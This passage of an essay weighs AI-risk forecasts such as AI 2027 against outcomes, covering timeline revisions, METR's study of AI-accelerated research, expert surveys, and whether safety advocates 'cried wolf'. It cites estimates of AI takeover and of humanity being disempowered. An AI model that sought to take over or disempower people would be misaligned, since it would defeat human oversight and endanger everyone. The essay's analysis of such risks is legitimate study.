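Progress on the measurable predictions had been about 65 per cent as fast as the scenario forecast. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85 per cent on a programming test by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's value reached $500 billion several months later than predicted, but its revenue was slightly above the forecast, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

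In the scenario, AI also goes from fully automated programming to superintelligence during 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the scenario's speed, this would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. Anyone can repeat this calculation.

The main difference between updating a forecast and rescuing it is whether a miss changes the forecast. When the flood Dorothy Martin had prophesied didn't come, she said her group's vigil had prevented it, so she didn't count the failure against her prophecy. Kokotajlo and Lifland changed their forecast in response to their misses, by an amount that depended on how large the misses were.

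They were still grading their own predictions, with some freedom in how to do it. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75 per cent, instead of the 65 they got by averaging the categories. They also admitted that a graph they had published with the scenario contained an error. AI's ability to complete long programming tasks was growing at 66 per cent of the speed predicted in that graph, but was slightly ahead of what they say was their model's real forecast. One critic objected that the most important measure, how much AI was speeding up AI research, had reached only 17 per cent of what they had predicted.

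Grades from an outsider would be more convincing. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a different forecast, a 2024 essay that expected AGI by 2027. It rates three major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, and four as open or too early to judge. The grader also stated in advance what evidence would change each verdict, which makes a later miss harder to explain away.

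By August 2026, the AI Futures Project thought events were moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's speed. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) also lists further predictions that had turned out wrong. For example, in the scenario the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects into one by the middle of 2026, but this had not happened.

Three months later their model erred badly in the other direction, by underestimating how fast AI would improve. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do, had sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks. They estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Even the most aggressive version of the August model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4 per cent. Lifland and colleagues reported this failure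 themselves, and the METR study was the largest single reason for their new date of 2027.

Outsiders can hardly check that study. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI published fuller data about its own work in the same month and found only a small increase in speed on a similar measure. Moving a forecast from about 2030 to 2027 seems too large a change to base largely on hidden evidence from one company, at least for anyone who hasn't seen it.

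All these revisions concern when powerful AI will arrive. They help little in judging whether it will be dangerous, and Kokotajlo and Lifland believed throughout that it would be.

### Who is alarmed now

In 2014 the people warning about AI were clearly a small group, but some calls for AI companies to slow down now have wider support. In July 2026 more than 1,100 people from AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed him, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

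Surveys show that the worry extends beyond these companies. When the research group AI Impacts questioned AI researchers in 2023, 53 per cent thought an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, was at least as likely as not. The median researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5 per cent.

Landau-Taylor dismisses such surveys in Palladium. He argues that collecting many guesses doesn't make them informative, and cites work by the forecasting researchers Ezra Karger, Pavel Atanasov and Philip Tetlock. But Karger is also corresponding author on the 2025 paper by Murphy and colleagues, which collects experts' guesses about AI. If Landau-Taylor is right, the panel's reassuring date of 2050 is no more informative than the alarming ones.

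The stronger warnings still come from few people. Mother Jones describes the nonprofits that fear an AI takeover as a small world, noting that Christiano is married to Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR. Someone who signs a letter about the pace of development needn't believe that AI may overthrow a government next year, so the 1,100 signatures don't all count as support for Christiano's six months.

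The warnings also have prominent doubters. The Indian Express names Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, and President Trump as opponents of a slowdown. Huang has a commercial interest, because AI companies buy Nvidia's chips.

Amodei's interests are harder to judge. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) points out that while he asked the industry to slow down, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had sped up its own development. Fear of a product can make it seem powerful, and a slowdown that everyone observed might protect a company that was already among the leaders. But a slowdown would also delay the products that investors are paying for. These motives are a reason to give less weight to what either man says, but they don't show which of them is right.

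Some people who warn about AI have risked money by speaking out. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, which put shares worth about $2 million at risk. He kept them after staff protested and the company backed down, as Sözcü's *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı* recounts. His refusal is good evidence that he means what he says, but William Miller's followers were also sincere, and they were wrong.

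METR is also not fully independent. It takes no money from AI companies but depends on them for access. During the Anthropic study, the company offered one co-author a job, which the co-author declined.

The critics' comparison is therefore weaker now, because they can no longer say that only a handful of enthusiasts want action on AI. But wide support doesn't make a warning true. Of the eight warnings scored earlier, two of the false ones, about swine flu and famine, had wide expert support, while every true one came from a small group.

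### If, unless and probably

Urgency and calls to act have become more prominent. In April 2025, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues) described its scenario as "not a recommendation or exhortation" and gave two endings, one with a slowdown and one with a race. By November 2026, several of the people who wrote it were calling it incredibly urgent to pause, or at least slow down substantially, if a superhuman AI researcher is coming in 2027. They wanted all the companies to stop together and governments to then sign an international agreement.

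This warning has both features, but unlike Miller's prophecy, it is conditional. Miller taught that his followers could save themselves by repenting but could not stop the world from ending in 1844. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He hopes they will do better, and thinks they should probably slow down now to gain time for the security and rules they will need later.

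A conditional warning is harder to test, because we see only what happens under the condition that is met. Suppose Christiano puts the chance of a takeover at 50 per cent without a slowdown and 20 per cent with a careful one, while a rival says 1 per cent in both cases. If nobody slows down and no takeover happens, the odds that Christiano is right rather than the rival should fall by about half (0.5 / 0.99). If people do slow down carefully and no takeover happens, those odds should fall by only about a fifth (0.8 / 0.99), so the safe outcome is much weaker evidence against him.

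Forecasters can also use conditions as excuses when a forecast fails. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project decided that all its forecasts would assume AI development goes as fast as is technically possible. The group had been unclear about this, and some members had been assuming different things. If 2027 passes without a superhuman AI researcher, the group could say that somebody must have slowed down. A real slowdown would leave evidence, though, such as paused training runs or new laws. But companies slow down for many reasons, including a shortage of money, and it would help if the forecasters said beforehand which reasons count.

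Most of the recent warnings also give probabilities. Kokotajlo told an interviewer in 2026 that the present course had about a 70 per cent chance of ending in a catastrophe such as human extinction, and put the chance of superintelligence by 2029 at about 50 per cent. Zvi thinks it unlikely but realistic that humanity will lose control of its future during 2027. Unlike someone who believes in a fixed date for the end of the world, he advises people to make plans that work whether or not superintelligence arrives that year.

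The probabilities don't always reach the public, and the warners are partly to blame. In March 2025 Kokotajlo told a reporter that AI would be "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so" (The Star, *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead*, 2025), though his own median at the time was 2028. The AI Futures Project later complained that newspapers had wrongly made its authors sound confident about 2027. They had stressed their uncertainty in the scenario, but a newspaper reader would have seen only a flat prediction.

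### Looking for predictions that failed

The technology columnist Kevin Roose said AI safety advocates had a problem with crying wolf. He explained that people were discounting the warnings because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world." The defender of the AI warnings who had looked for old fears about trains and electricity also tested this accusation, in an essay from early 2025, by looking for a specific prediction of an AI catastrophe whose date had passed.

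She first checked several people who had made the accusation and found that none cited a failed prediction. Some had treated calls for regulation as predictions of disaster. Others had accused Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2023 that machines smarter than people might arrive in 5 to 20 years, a forecast that can't fail until 2043.

Then she asked on Twitter for examples. None of the replies met her standard, but a few were embarrassing. A nonprofit called The Future Society had proposed strict rules for models above a certain size because they might threaten humanity if badly misaligned. Models of that size were already in public use. Another reply, which she couldn't confirm, said that the protest group StopAI had once demanded the deletion of all such models and later removed the demand from its website. Someone else mentioned GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI withheld in 2019, but the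 company was worried about misinformation and other misuse, not extinction.

The search was less thorough than it sounds. Fewer than 10,000 people saw her request, and she admitted that most of her followers were on her side of the debate. If the search had an even chance of finding a failed prediction if one existed, finding none should only halve the odds that there was one. Her standard also excluded vague predictions and those about other technologies, such as Yudkowsky's failed prediction about nanotechnology.

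Many of the dated forecasts are only now coming due. Anthropic, for instance, predicted that very powerful AI would arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restates this as a claim that people can check and gives it about a 6 per cent chance of coming true. If the prediction fails, critics will be able to point to a missed date, though it was a date for the arrival of powerful AI and not for a catastrophe.

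Landau-Taylor sees the lack of failed predictions as part of the problem. He complains that the most careful thinkers speak only of possible scenarios, so they are "never publicly proven wrong" when their fears don't come true. He adds that they still lend their authority to popular versions of their warnings that leave out the caveats. Kokotajlo's remark to the reporter suggests that these thinkers sometimes leave out the caveats themselves.

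But caveats don't always protect a forecast. The AI Futures Project attached many to *AI 2027* and still had to report that it had got the pace wrong, and then that its later model had been wrong too. A forecaster who gives probabilities for many smaller events can build up a bad record without ever claiming certainty. The complaint is much stronger against Yudkowsky, who now refuses to give dates. The essay leaves open whether this is to his credit or an enormous cop-out. It does acknowledge the difficulty of his position, since critics call people who name a date false prophets and say that those who don't can never be proved wrong.

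She set her own deadline of ten years at the most, or about 2035. If AI capable of disempowering humanity has not appeared by then, she thinks it will be fair to say that the AI safety community cried wolf.
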